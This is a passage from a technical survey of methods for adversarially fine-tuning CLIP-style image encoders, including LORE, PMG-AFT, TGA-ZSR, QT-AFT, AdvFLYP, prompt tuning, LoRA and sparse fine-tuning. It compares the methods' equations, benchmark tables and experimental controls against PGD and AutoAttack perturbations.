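$$\min_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[L_{\text{FARE}}(x)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\phi(x) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2 \leq \rho \, \|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

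The number ρ is the largest squared drift allowed, as a share of the embedding's squared length. Gradient descent cannot enforce such a limit directly, so LORE turns it into a penalty with a variable weight λ(x), known as a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\max_{\lambda \geq 0} \; \min_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[L_{\text{FARE}}(x) + \lambda(x)\left(\|\phi(x) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2 - \rho \, \|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2\right)\right]$$

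A small two-layer network computes λ from the image's original embedding. For each batch, the program runs the attack, updates the encoder five times and then updates the small network once. λ rises for images that have drifted past the limit, which penalizes their drift more heavily in the next round, and falls for images within the limit. When Khodabandeh and colleagues replaced the small network with a single λ for all images, clean accuracy stayed about the same but robust accuracy was clearly lower.

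The limit implies that no cosine similarity can change by more than 2√ρ, by the same argument as FARE's theorem. Khodabandeh and colleagues most often use ρ = 0.1 for CLIP, which allows a change of 0.63. In the two-number example, this permits a squared shift of 2.5, so (3, 4) could move to (4, 3), which would change the classification from dog to cat. LORE's practical value is that it makes training more stable. The limit is only approximate because the small network cannot enforce it exactly for every image, but the clean distances did settle below it in the training runs.

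Khodabandeh and colleagues compared ViT-B/32 models on the 13 datasets that Schlarmann and colleagues used. The original CLIP has a clean accuracy of 64.0% on them. Here the robust columns are for attacks at 2/255:

| Training radius | FARE, clean | LORE, clean | FARE, robust | LORE, robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 | 60.0% | 60.5% | 17.0% | 20.8% |
| 2/255 | 54.1% | 57.0% | 26.7% | 29.6% |
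| 4/255 | 44.7% | 50.2% | 30.1% | 35.0% |
| 8/255 | 31.0% | 41.2% | 23.8% | 31.9% |
| 10/255 | 28.0% | 41.2% | 22.2% | 30.3% |

LORE is more accurate than FARE throughout the table, and its lead on clean images grows with the radius, as expected if LORE fixes an instability that large radii cause. However, the FARE models in this table look undertrained. Schlarmann and colleagues' own ViT-B/32, trained at 4/255, reached 48.6% clean and 33.7% robust accuracy on the same datasets under the same two attacks. Against that model, LORE's lead at 4/255 is 1.6 points rather than 5.5 on clean images, and 1.3 rather than 4.9 on attacked ones.

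Batch size is a likely cause. Schlarmann and colleagues updated the weights after every 128 images, or about 20,000 times in two epochs. Khodabandeh and colleagues put 448 images on each GPU. If all eight of their GPUs worked on one run, three epochs gave FARE only about 1,100 updates and LORE, with five per batch, about 5,400. In their tests, LORE did better with three or five encoder updates per batch than with one. They report that LORE often reaches a given robust accuracy in fewer minutes than FARE, even with the extra updates, but some of LORE's gain may come from those updates rather than from the limit on drift.

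The case for LORE is stronger at large radii and on other encoders. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a ViT-B/16 version of CLIP trained at 8/255 kept 70.5% clean accuracy with LORE and 26.5% with FARE. Because neither loss involves text, both methods also work on DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. With a fixed classifier on top, its ViT-B/14 version trained at 8/255 scored 80.5% on clean ImageNet images with LORE and 69.4% with FARE. Under attack at 8/255, it scored 21.8% with LORE and 16.0% with FARE. For the smaller ViT-S/14 at 4/255, LORE was eight points more accurate than FARE on clean images but no more robust.

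In principle, a limit on drift can only hurt FARE's objective, because it rules out some encoders and adds none. Khodabandeh and colleagues prove a bound on how much it can hurt, and attribute LORE's better results to the limit steering training away from poor solutions. Loosening the limit by raising ρ made their models more robust but less accurate on clean images, so staying close to the original encoder does reduce robustness.

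Malik and colleagues (2026) go further and conclude that any method that keeps an encoder compatible with the original CLIP limits how robust it can be. They obtained much more robust versions of LLaVA using encoders without this constraint. But those encoders had also been adversarially pretrained on web-scale data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of compatibility. Dropping compatibility also meant retraining LLaVA with the new encoder.

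## Adding regularisers, richer text and web data

FARE trains without text. Other methods keep text in the training, as TeCoA does, but change something else. Some add a regulariser, an extra loss term that keeps the model close to a reference, usually the original CLIP. Others replace bare class names with captions or descriptions, and one replaces ImageNet with images and text from the web.

### PMG-AFT: staying close to CLIP's probabilities

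PMG-AFT (Pre-trained Model Guided Adversarial Fine-Tuning) is the method that Wang and colleagues were testing when they compared full fine-tuning with visual prompts on TinyImageNet. It attacks images exactly as TeCoA does, but the weight update uses more information. The attacked image z also goes through a frozen copy of CLIP, and the clean image x goes through the trainable encoder. If p stands for the class probabilities from the trainable model and $p_{\text{org}}$ for those from the frozen one, the loss is

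$$L_{\text{PMG}} = L_{\text{TeCoA}}(z, y) + \alpha \, \text{KL}\left(p(z) \,\|\, p_{\text{org}}(z)\right) + \beta \, \text{KL}\left(p(z) \,\|\, p(x)\right)$$

The KL divergence, $\text{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_k P_k \log(P_k/Q_k)$, is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. Wang and colleagues set both weights to 1.

The frozen copy has no defence against attacks, so its term can push the trainable model towards the wrong answer. Suppose the trainable model gives an attacked photograph of a dog 60% for "dog" and 40% for "cat", while the frozen CLIP gives it 30% and 70%. The trainable model gives the clean photograph 95% and 5%. The three terms are then 0.51, 0.19 and 0.56. Raising the trainable model's probability of "dog" for the attacked photograph lowers the first and third terms but increases the second.

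The ablation fits this picture. These are averages over 16 datasets after fine-tuning on TinyImageNet, under PGD-10 at 1/255:

| Loss | Clean | Robust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TeCoA | 47.0% | 27.0% |
| TeCoA + frozen-CLIP term | 58.3% | 28.4% |
| TeCoA + frozen-CLIP term + clean-image term | 55.7% | 32.0% |

PMG-AFT's frozen-CLIP term recovers most of the clean accuracy that TeCoA loses but adds little robustness. Its clean-image term adds 3.6 points of robustness but lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points. The robustness gain is entirely on other datasets, since robust accuracy on TinyImageNet itself fell from 19.3% to 14.8%. Under AutoAttack, PMG-AFT averaged 17.9% robust accuracy across 16 datasets, compared with 10.3% for TeCoA.

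Wang and colleagues also tried penalising differences between embeddings instead of probabilities. With an ℓ2 distance on the features, clean accuracy fell to 38.3% and robust accuracy to 22.9%, which is worse than using no regulariser. With cosine distance, clean accuracy was 53.0% and robust accuracy 24.5%. The scale of the ℓ2 term may partly explain its poor results, because distances between raw embeddings can be far larger than a cross-entropy of one or two. If they were, a weight of 1 would let the penalty dominate training.

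### TGA-ZSR: matching attention maps

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, start from an observation about where CLIP finds the object that a text names. They take the vector for each image patch and compute its dot product with the text embedding of the correct class:

$$A(x) = \left[h_1(x) \cdot \psi(t_y), \; \ldots, \; h_P(x) \cdot \psi(t_y)\right]$$

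Here $h_j$ is the vector for patch j. A ViT-B/32 cuts an image into 7 × 7 patches, so the map has 49 values. The program enlarges the map to the size of the image and normalises it. On a clean photograph of an animal, the map is often brightest on the head. After an attack, the bright area tends to move to the background or to another object.

Their method, TGA-ZSR, adds two terms that pull the map back to where the original CLIP had it on the clean image:

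$$L_{\text{TGA}} = L_{\text{TeCoA}}(z, y) + \alpha \, \|A(z) - A_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2 + \beta \, \|A(x) - A_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2$$

The first term corrects the attacked image's map, and the second limits changes to the clean image's map. FARE uses the same reference but compares only the class token. TGA-ZSR constrains the patches only in the direction of the correct class name.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned on TinyImageNet and tested on 16 datasets under PGD-100 at 1/255:

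| Loss | Clean | Robust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy only | 45.0% | 29.5% |
| + attacked-map term | 50.0% | 31.7% |
| + clean-map term | 56.5% | 42.0% |
| Both terms, with Grad-CAM maps | 45.0% | 29.5% |

The clean-map term produces the largest gain in robustness, which is odd because it uses no attacked images. In PMG-AFT, staying close to the original CLIP mostly helped clean accuracy. A jump like this can occur when the attack's gradients become less useful but the model is no harder to fool, and TGA-ZSR's lead over PMG-AFT almost vanishes in Yu and colleagues' own AutoAttack test.

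In the last row, a control, Yu and colleagues replaced the text-guided maps with maps from Grad-CAM, a standard method for drawing a vision model's attention maps. The result is within 0.1 points of cross-entropy alone, so the two extra terms contributed almost nothing with these maps. Either the text is essential, or Grad-CAM maps give the training too little to learn from. Yu and colleagues take the result as support for their overall design because it comes close to PMG-AFT's.

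### QT-AFT: captions

If a photograph shows a dog beside a pond, TeCoA's prompt mentions only the dog. QT-AFT (Quality Text-guided Adversarial Fine-Tuning), the method in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, uses a caption for the whole scene. Before training, the generative model InternVL-2.5-8B writes about 50 words on each ImageNet picture, which is roughly as much as CLIP's text encoder can read. The loss then adds a caption term to FARE's distance:

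$$L_{\text{QT}} = \|\phi(z_i) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x_i)\|_2^2 \; - \; \lambda \log \frac{\exp\left(\cos(\phi(z_i), \psi(c_i))/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\cos(\phi(z_i), \psi(c_j))/\tau\right)}$$

where $c_i$ is the caption of image i, the sum runs over the 128 captions in the batch, and λ is 10. The attack raises both terms together, so it pushes the image away from its clean embedding and from its caption.

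The case for captions rests on a measurement of what different attacks damage. The table gives average cosine similarities in CLIP's embedding space for 10,000 ImageNet images:

| The attack pushes the image away from | Similarity to clean image | Similarity to class name | Similarity to caption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (no attack) | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Its class name, as in TeCoA | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
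| Its clean embedding, as in FARE | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Its caption | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Its clean embedding and caption, as in QT-AFT | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

TeCoA's attack leaves much of the similarity to the caption intact, so TeCoA gets little practice at defending it.

A useful control keeps FARE's term and the ImageNet pictures but uses class names instead of captions. All the encoders are ViT-B/16, trained at 4/255 and tested at the same radius with the two PGD variants from AutoAttack:

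| Training | 16 other datasets, clean | 16 other datasets, robust | ImageNet, robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FARE | 50.3% | 22.4% | 20.0% |
| FARE + class names | 49.7% | 23.3% | 26.9% |
| FARE + captions (QT-AFT) | 51.6% | 25.8% | 19.6% |

Training with captions instead of class names raises robust accuracy by 2.5 points on unfamiliar datasets but lowers it by 7.3 points on ImageNet. The richer text is probably the main reason, though the wrong answers each image is compared against also change, from a fixed list of class names to the other captions in the batch.

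*Quality Text, Robust Vision* also tests which words in the captions matter. Removing adjectives and adverbs lowered robust accuracy from 25.8% to 24.3%. Removing function words such as "on" and "the" lowered it to 24.9%, removing nouns lowered it to 23.2%, and shuffling the words lowered it to 24.0%. The paper concludes that descriptive words and grammar help robustness. But captions reduced to their nouns, which lack both adjectives and function words, scored 25.6%, almost as much as the full text. Changing λ also moved the average by up to 1.4 points, so small differences between these runs are hard to interpret.

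The captioner's quality matters only a little. Captions from a 2-billion-parameter model gave 24.7%, and those from Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave 25.5%. Writing the captions with the 8-billion-parameter model took ten days on two A100 GPUs, whereas fine-tuning the encoder took ten hours on one.

On the larger ViT-L/14, captions improved clean accuracy but not average robustness. Over 12 datasets, QT-AFT scored 57.2% on clean images and 24.7% under attack, compared with 54.5% and 25.5% for FARE. FARE's lead under attack comes from the two-class PatchCamelyon dataset, where QT-AFT fell to 28.4% and FARE stayed at 48.0%. Over the other 11 datasets, QT-AFT's robust accuracy is 0.8 points higher.

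### SAFT: several descriptions for each class

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, use one target per class rather than a caption for each image, but build it from several descriptions. They argue that an attack on a single template overfits to the wording. To show this, they attacked photographs from six animal classes to lower their similarity to "A photo of a {label}". That similarity fell for every image, but similarity to descriptions from a language model, such as "A platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill", fell for only 64.8%. A third measure, which compares crops of the image with such descriptions, fell for 28.6%.

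Zhang and colleagues infer that these attacks often fail to fool CLIP once the text is richer. The measurement doesn't quite establish this, because CLIP predicts the class whose text is most similar to the image. An attack can raise an image's similarity to the correct class and still succeed if it raises the similarity to a wrong class by more.

Their method, SAFT, asks a language model what each class looks like. CLIP's text encoder ranks the answers by similarity to the class name, and SAFT keeps the top five in order to discard hallucinations. The attack lowers the average similarity between the image and these K descriptions, and the training raises it again:

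$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos\left(\phi(x), \psi(t_y^{(k)})\right) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\|\phi(x)\|} \cdot m_y, \qquad m_y = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\psi(t_y^{(k)})}{\|\psi(t_y^{(k)})\|}$$

The right-hand side shows that the ensemble acts as a single text vector, its average $m_y$, much like the average that Radford and colleagues took over 80 templates. SAFT's attack therefore still has one target per class, though that target carries more information about the class.

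In the experiments, SAFT uses these descriptions inside TGA-ZSR's loss, so TGA-ZSR is the right baseline. After fine-tuning on TinyImageNet, SAFT's robust accuracy over 15 other datasets was 35.4% under PGD-100 at 1/255, compared with 31.5% for TGA-ZSR. Without the hallucination filter it was 33.6%, so the filter accounts for nearly half of the gain. Under AutoAttack, SAFT scored 30.1% and TGA-ZSR 28.9%. This 1.2-point lead is about as large as the standard deviation between SAFT's training runs under PGD-100 (1.04 points).

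Zhang and colleagues also tested 13 prompt templates on three datasets. SAFT beat TGA-ZSR by 6.4 points on the usual "This is a photo of a {label}" and by at most 7.0 on unfamiliar ones such as "a tattoo of the {label}". Because the gap was not clearly larger on the unfamiliar templates, overfitting to one template is probably not TGA-ZSR's main weakness, and the descriptions seem to help for a more general reason.

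Two related methods change the structure of the targets. Dong and colleagues (ICCV 2025) represent an image and its augmented copies as one subspace and a prompt and its synonyms as another, then align the subspaces instead of single embeddings. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) aligns images with classes at several levels of a hierarchy, so the encoder also learns to resist attacks on broad categories such as "mammal".

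### AdvFLYP: web data and CLIP's own loss

The methods above use images from ImageNet or TinyImageNet. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, argue that this departs too far from CLIP's pretraining on varied web images and their text. Their method, AdvFLYP, resumes that pretraining but attacks the images and keeps the text encoder frozen.

In place of CLIP's unreleased training data, Xing and colleagues drew one million pairs at random from LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with their text. The loss is CLIP's contrastive loss from the first section, and the attack maximises it over a whole batch of N pairs at once:

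$$\min_{\phi} \; \max_{\|\delta_1\|_\infty, \ldots, \|\delta_N\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}\left(\{(x_i + \delta_i, \, t_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

In TeCoA, attacking one image does not affect the loss of another. Here, the loss compares how well each text matches its own image with how well it matches every other image in the batch, so a perturbation can raise the loss by moving an image away from its own text or towards another image's text.

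Xing and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 against perturbations of up to 1/255, using two PGD steps and batches of 256. They stopped training after ten epochs without improvement in robustness on TinyImageNet, so labelled images still played a small role. Batches below 256 gave poor results. Batches of 512 and 1,024 improved clean accuracy but lowered robustness, perhaps because two steps are too few to find strong perturbations for so many images jointly.

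A full version, AdvFLYP-full, adds two regularisers. The logit term is PMG-AFT's pair of KL divergences, computed over the texts in the batch instead of a list of classes. (Logits are the scores that a softmax turns into probabilities.) The feature term compares embeddings directly:

$$L_{\text{feat}} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\|U(z) - U_{\text{org}}(z)\|_F + \|U(z) - U(x)\|_F\right]$$

Each row of U is one image's embedding, scaled to length one, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Like the logit term, this term compares the trainable encoder's output on attacked images with the frozen encoder's output on the same images, and with the trainable encoder's own output on clean images.

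Xing and colleagues retrained the other methods on ImageNet. The table gives averages over 14 datasets, with AutoAttack at 1/255 in the robust column:

| Training | Clean | Robust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 0.1% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| TeCoA + logit term (PMG-AFT) | 54.3% | 33.9% |
| TeCoA + feature term | 52.3% | 32.9% |
| TeCoA + both terms | 54.2% | 33.9% |
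| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP + logit term | 53.9% | 37.4% |
| AdvFLYP + feature term | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| AdvFLYP + both terms (AdvFLYP-full) | 55.8% | 37.7% |

Without regularisers, AdvFLYP beats TeCoA by 2.8 points under attack and 2.9 on clean images. The logit term adds 2.5 points of robustness, and the feature term adds 3.2 points of clean accuracy. Using both terms loses some of the feature term's benefit but still improves both robustness and clean accuracy.

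Results vary widely across the datasets behind this average. On Stanford Cars, AdvFLYP-full reached 24.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 11.8% for TeCoA, as one would expect if web text includes the names of car models that ImageNet groups together. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, AdvFLYP without regularisers reached 4.7%, compared with 13.1% for TeCoA. The regularisers help less against stronger attacks. At 2/255 they add 1.3 points to AdvFLYP's 19.0%, and at 4/255 they slightly reduce its 4.2%.

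The feature term's benefit seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that penalising feature differences did harm. Xing and colleagues attribute the difference to noisy web pairs, which they think lead to attacks that distort the embeddings more, leaving the term more to correct. Their own results suggest that the formula matters too, since their feature term slightly improved TeCoA on labelled ImageNet images, without any web data. The term uses embeddings of length one, which keeps the penalty from dominating the rest of the loss.

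### Separating the loss, the text and the data

AdvFLYP changes three things in TeCoA at once, namely the loss, the text and the images. Xing and colleagues ran two further controls that help to separate them. In one, they applied the contrastive loss to ImageNet with its ordinary class names. In the other, they had Qwen2.5-VL-3B caption every ImageNet training image and fine-tuned on those captions. Side by side with the regularised models, again under AutoAttack at 1/255, the results are:

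| Images | Text | Loss | Regularisers | Robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | Class names | Cross-entropy | Logit | 33.9% |
| ImageNet | Class names | Contrastive | Logit | 33.3% |
| ImageNet | Captions | Contrastive | Both | 36.9% |
| Web | Web text | Contrastive | Both | 37.7% |

The contrastive loss alone does not improve robustness. Captions give the largest gain, 3.6 points, while moving to web data adds only 0.8. Xing and colleagues stress that captioned ImageNet still falls short of web data, but the captions recover most of the difference between PMG-AFT and AdvFLYP-full. This agrees with the QT-AFT control, where captions also beat class names on the same images.

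However, the step from class names to captions changes more than the text. In a random batch of 256 ImageNet images, more than a fifth share a class with another image in the batch. For these images, the contrastive loss treats an identical prompt as a wrong answer and pushes the image away from its own class name. Captions remove this conflict, which may account for some of the 3.6 points. The step also adds the feature term, but this is unlikely to explain much, since the term added almost no robustness to AdvFLYP, with or without the logit term.

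Web data may matter more for clean accuracy. When Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 clean images, web image-text pairs left its average accuracy over the 14 datasets at 62.1%, while labelled ImageNet images lowered it to 60.5%. This comparison again changes both the images and the text. None of these experiments separates the two effects by captioning the web images with the same model that captioned ImageNet.

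The amount of data has a clearer effect than its origin. With 100,000 web pairs instead of a million, AdvFLYP-full scored 53.7% on clean images and 31.8% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack score is 5.9 points lower than with the full million, and slightly lower than that of TeCoA trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images.

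## Which weights to train: prompts, adapters, sparse subsets and the text encoder

Most of the methods described so far update every weight in the vision encoder. Others train only a small part of the model, such as the wording of the prompt or a few percent of the weights. This saves memory but hardly any time, because the attack still has to run through the whole network.

### What freezing weights saves

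During training, GPU memory holds the weights, a gradient for each trained weight, the optimiser's running averages, and the activations (the layers' intermediate outputs). Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two averages per trained weight. At four bytes per number, freezing a weight therefore saves 12 bytes, and freezing all 86 million weights of a ViT-B saves about 1 GB. Most of the activations still have to be stored, and they often take up the most memory.

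Several methods use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ of size d × k and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

The rank r limits the change to r independent directions. B usually starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, used r = 16 on the query and value matrices, two of the matrices in each attention layer. In a ViT-B, each of these is 768 × 768:

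| Trained part | Trained numbers | Gradients and Adam averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole matrix | 768 × 768 = 589,824 | 7.1 MB |
| Rank-16 adapter | 16 × 768 + 768 × 16 = 24,576 | 0.3 MB |

Two such adapters in each of the 12 layers together have 589,824 parameters, as many as one full matrix and 0.7% of the encoder's total.

Freezing weights leaves the attack's compute unchanged, because the gradient for the pixels still has to pass back through every layer. For a layer that computes Wx, the backward pass multiplies the incoming gradient g by $W^\top$ to get the gradient for the previous layer, and separately computes $gx^\top$ to update W. Freezing W removes only the second product, which the attack doesn't use. If the forward pass and the two products each take one unit of time, ten attack steps and a full weight update take 10 × 2 + 3 = 23 units. Freezing almost all the weights reduces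 that to 22.

### Learned text prompts

The smallest updates change only the prompt. Li, Guan and colleagues found in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* that robustness depends on the prompt's wording. Replacing the nonsense prefix "nsek ljsd iofw enjk" with "this is a photo of a" raised average robust accuracy under PGD-100 from 8.5% to 10.6% across 11 datasets.

Their method, Adversarial Prompt Tuning (APT), replaces the prefix with M learned vectors of 512 numbers each:

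$$t_j = [v_1, \ldots, v_M, c_j]$$

where $c_j$ is the word embedding of class j's name. Both encoders stay frozen. With M = 16, APT trains 8,192 numbers if all classes share the vectors. A second version gives each class its own vectors, which comes to about 8.2 million numbers for 1,000 classes. Each training step attacks the images with PGD-3, using the current prompts, and then updates the vectors to lower the cross-entropy.

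Prompt tuning can avoid most of the attack's computation. If the attack always uses the prompt "a photo of a", neither the model's weights nor the attack's target changes during training, so you can compute the attacked images once and reuse their embeddings. Li and colleagues tried this, but attacking the latest learned prompts worked much better.

They started from a ViT-B/32 that TeCoA had already made robust. The table gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under PGD-100 at 4/255, averaged over the 11 datasets:

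| Trained part | 1 image per class | 16 images per class | All images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (hand-written prompts) | 33.0% / 10.3% | 33.0% / 10.3% | 33.0% / 10.3% |
| Visual prompt | 32.2% / 10.5% | 32.7% / 11.3% | 34.4% / 13.1% |
| New linear head | 19.2% / 8.5% | 51.5% / 22.9% | 54.9% / 27.5% |
| APT, shared vectors | 33.1% / 11.4% | 51.1% / 20.2% | 54.9% / 24.8% |
| APT, vectors per class | 28.1% / 8.1% | 54.2% / 20.7% | 59.4% / 27.0% |

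(For ImageNet, "all" means 100 images per class.)

With all the data, APT more than doubles robust accuracy, although it can't make the image embeddings more stable. It only moves the class embeddings to where the model classifies attacked images more accurately. A linear head can move its class vectors more freely and ends up slightly more robust, but it can't handle new classes.

Much of APT's gain comes from fitting each dataset. When Li and colleagues trained shared vectors on ImageNet and tested them on the ten other datasets, robust accuracy rose by only 1.7 points over TeCoA and clean accuracy by 1.1. The learned vectors are also hard to interpret. For example, when a single vector was trained on a flower dataset, the closest vocabulary entry was "wannabe".

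*Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* tries to reduce overfitting by training on both clean and attacked images and penalising disagreement with a frozen CLIP. Its method, CAPT, learns vectors in several layers of both encoders. The paper reports that clean accuracy on ImageNet is 16.9 points higher than with earlier methods and robust accuracy is 7.5 points higher, averaged over training sets of different sizes.

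### Low-rank adapters

*Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie et al., 2025) introduces AdvCLIP-LoRA, which starts from ordinary CLIP weights and adds rank-2 adapters to the weight matrices of both encoders. Each adapter on a 768 × 768 matrix has only 3,072 parameters. The method trains separate adapters for each dataset, using 1, 4 or 16 images per class.

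Before each weight update, AdvCLIP-LoRA improves its perturbation τ times by the rule

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\left(\delta + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\delta L(x_i + \delta, y_i)\right)$$

where η is the step size and N the batch size. As printed, the rule averages the gradient over the batch and carries δ over to the next update, so all the images share one perturbation. PGD would find a separate one for each image, which is a stronger attack. Ghiasvand and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges, but the proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in δ, and deep networks generally don't satisfy this.

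The following averages over eight datasets are for a ViT-B/16 with τ = 6. The robust columns are for PGD-20 at 2/255:

| Images per class | Ordinary LoRA, clean | Ordinary LoRA, robust | AdvCLIP-LoRA, clean | AdvCLIP-LoRA, robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 78.1% | 8.3% | 63.2% | 20.1% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 8.9% | 79.6% | 59.8% |
| 16 | 85.0% | 10.0% | 83.8% | 67.0% |

Training on four images per class raises robust accuracy substantially with little loss of clean accuracy, while training on one image per class lowers clean accuracy by 15 points. The robust scores are probably too high, because adapters trained only on clean images still score 31.1% under this attack on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects. Stronger attacks at the same radius reduce an undefended CLIP's accuracy to almost zero. Ghiasvand and colleagues compare AdvCLIP-LoRA with ordinary adapters and with prompt tuning,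 but not with full adversarial fine-tuning on the same few images.

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents AdvLoRA, which uses far more data and a different model, BLIP. The task is to find the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. AdvLoRA trains 2.8 million parameters, and its COCO training set has 113,287 images.

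AdvLoRA mainly changes how LoRA initialises A and B. It clusters the columns of $W_0$, builds A and B from the cluster centres and the distances to them, and adjusts both until their product is close to $W_0$. A learned factor α scales the adapter's output. Unless α starts at zero, the adapter initially adds an approximate copy of the layer's own output, so training no longer starts from the original model. Ji and colleagues report an average recall of 76.1% on attacked COCO images with adversarial training, compared with 60.3% without it. The adapter's rank made little difference.

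*Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) trains even less of the model, with adapters only in the projection head, which produces the final embedding.

### Sparse weight selection

A method from October 2026 trains some of the original weights directly. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, first run one epoch of adversarial training and record the average size of each weight's gradient:

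$$s_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\nabla_{\theta_i} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right|\right]$$

They then freeze everything except the 5% of weights with the highest scores in the attention and feed-forward layers. In a ViT-B trained on CIFAR-10, the top 5% accounted for 67.7% of the total. (The method's acronym is SAFT, but it is unrelated to the SAFT of the previous section.)

The experiments use ordinary image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, not CLIP. These results are for a ViT-B after 40 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, trained and tested at 8/255 on one RTX 4090:

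| Training | Trained weights | Clean | AutoAttack | Peak memory | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 85.2 million | 85.0% | 41.2% | 6.55 GiB | 4.9 hours |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 4.7 million | 79.5% | 38.6% | 6.13 GiB | 7.1 hours |
| Sparse | 3.1 million | 82.6% | 41.6% | 5.58 GiB | 4.8 hours |

Freezing 96% of the weights reduced memory use by 15% but saved almost no time. LoRA was slower than full training, probably because its extra matrices add work to every forward and backward pass, including those used for the attack. The memory saving grows with model size, and Wang, Ding and Wang give figures of 2.2 GiB for a ViT-L and 4.5 GiB for a ViT-H with Adam. The full saving begins only after the first epoch, during which a score must be stored for every candidate weight.

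Sparse training also matched full training's robustness on a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with 49.3% accuracy under PGD-20 compared with 49.0%. It was less robust than full training on two other vision transformers, trailing under AutoAttack by 2.1 points on the smaller ViT-S and 2.7 points on Swin-B. Its clean accuracy was nearly five points lower on both.

Training a random 5% of the weights gave 11.9% robust accuracy under PGD-20. Choosing the weights by their gradients on clean images raised this to 25.4%, and choosing them by their gradients on attacked images raised it to 44.4%.

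However, Wang, Ding and Wang used the same training schedule for every selection, with an optimiser (SGD) that moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. At a learning rate that suits weights with large gradients, the others hardly move, so part of the advantage of selecting high-gradient weights may be faster learning. The selection stays fixed throughout training, but the set of high-gradient weights changes. By the tenth epoch, the two sets shared only 56% of their weights.

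### Robust and ordinary starting weights

A small update leaves most of the original model in place, so it matters more whether that model was robust to begin with. Hua and colleagues tested this by adversarially training a ViT-B/16 from three sets of weights: ordinary ImageNet weights, ordinary CLIP weights, and weights from adversarial pretraining on ImageNet. Each model received a new linear head, which they trained in every case. The table gives robust accuracy on Caltech256, a set of everyday objects, under PGD-10 at 8/255:

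| Trained part, besides the head | Ordinary ImageNet start | Ordinary CLIP start | Robust ImageNet start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All weights | 25.9% | 5.3% | 36.7% |
| Bias terms | 16.1% | 5.0% | 47.2% |
| Visual prompts in every layer | 9.9% | 4.9% | 46.8% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 1.1% | 4.9% | 45.2% |
| Nothing | 0.5% | 0.5% | 48.2% |

Training all the weights works best when starting from ordinary weights and worst when starting from robust ones. Training only a linear head leaves the embeddings unchanged, so it can't repair embeddings that an attack moves a long way or damage ones that are already stable. Full training from robust weights also does worse when the training images are clean, leaving 6.4% robust accuracy compared with 32.7% for training only the head.

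Part of the damage comes from the head's random starting values. Hua and colleagues first trained the head alone on attacked images, then trained all the weights. This made full training the most robust option and raised its average over five datasets from 40.0% to 46.3% for a Swin-B.

The CLIP results on Caltech256 seem to contradict AdvCLIP-LoRA, which also starts from ordinary CLIP weights. LoRA scored the same 4.9% with and without an attack, so that model was probably predicting the same class for every image. LoRA reached 41.0% from the same weights on CIFAR-10, so this failure isn't general. Hua and colleagues also replaced CLIP's text embeddings with a random head and tested at four times the radius that Ghiasvand and colleagues used for PGD.

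Li and colleagues found that APT, visual prompts and a linear head all failed to make an ordinary CLIP robust, and they blamed the small number of trained parameters. Results from the sparse method suggest that the number isn't the main limit. Starting from ordinary weights and training on TinyImageNet, it reached 14.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 14.9% from full training. LoRA trained more weights but reached only 4.9%, though it might have done better with a learning rate chosen for it. A small update can therefore make an ordinary model robust, at least on small images, if it changes the right weights inside the network.

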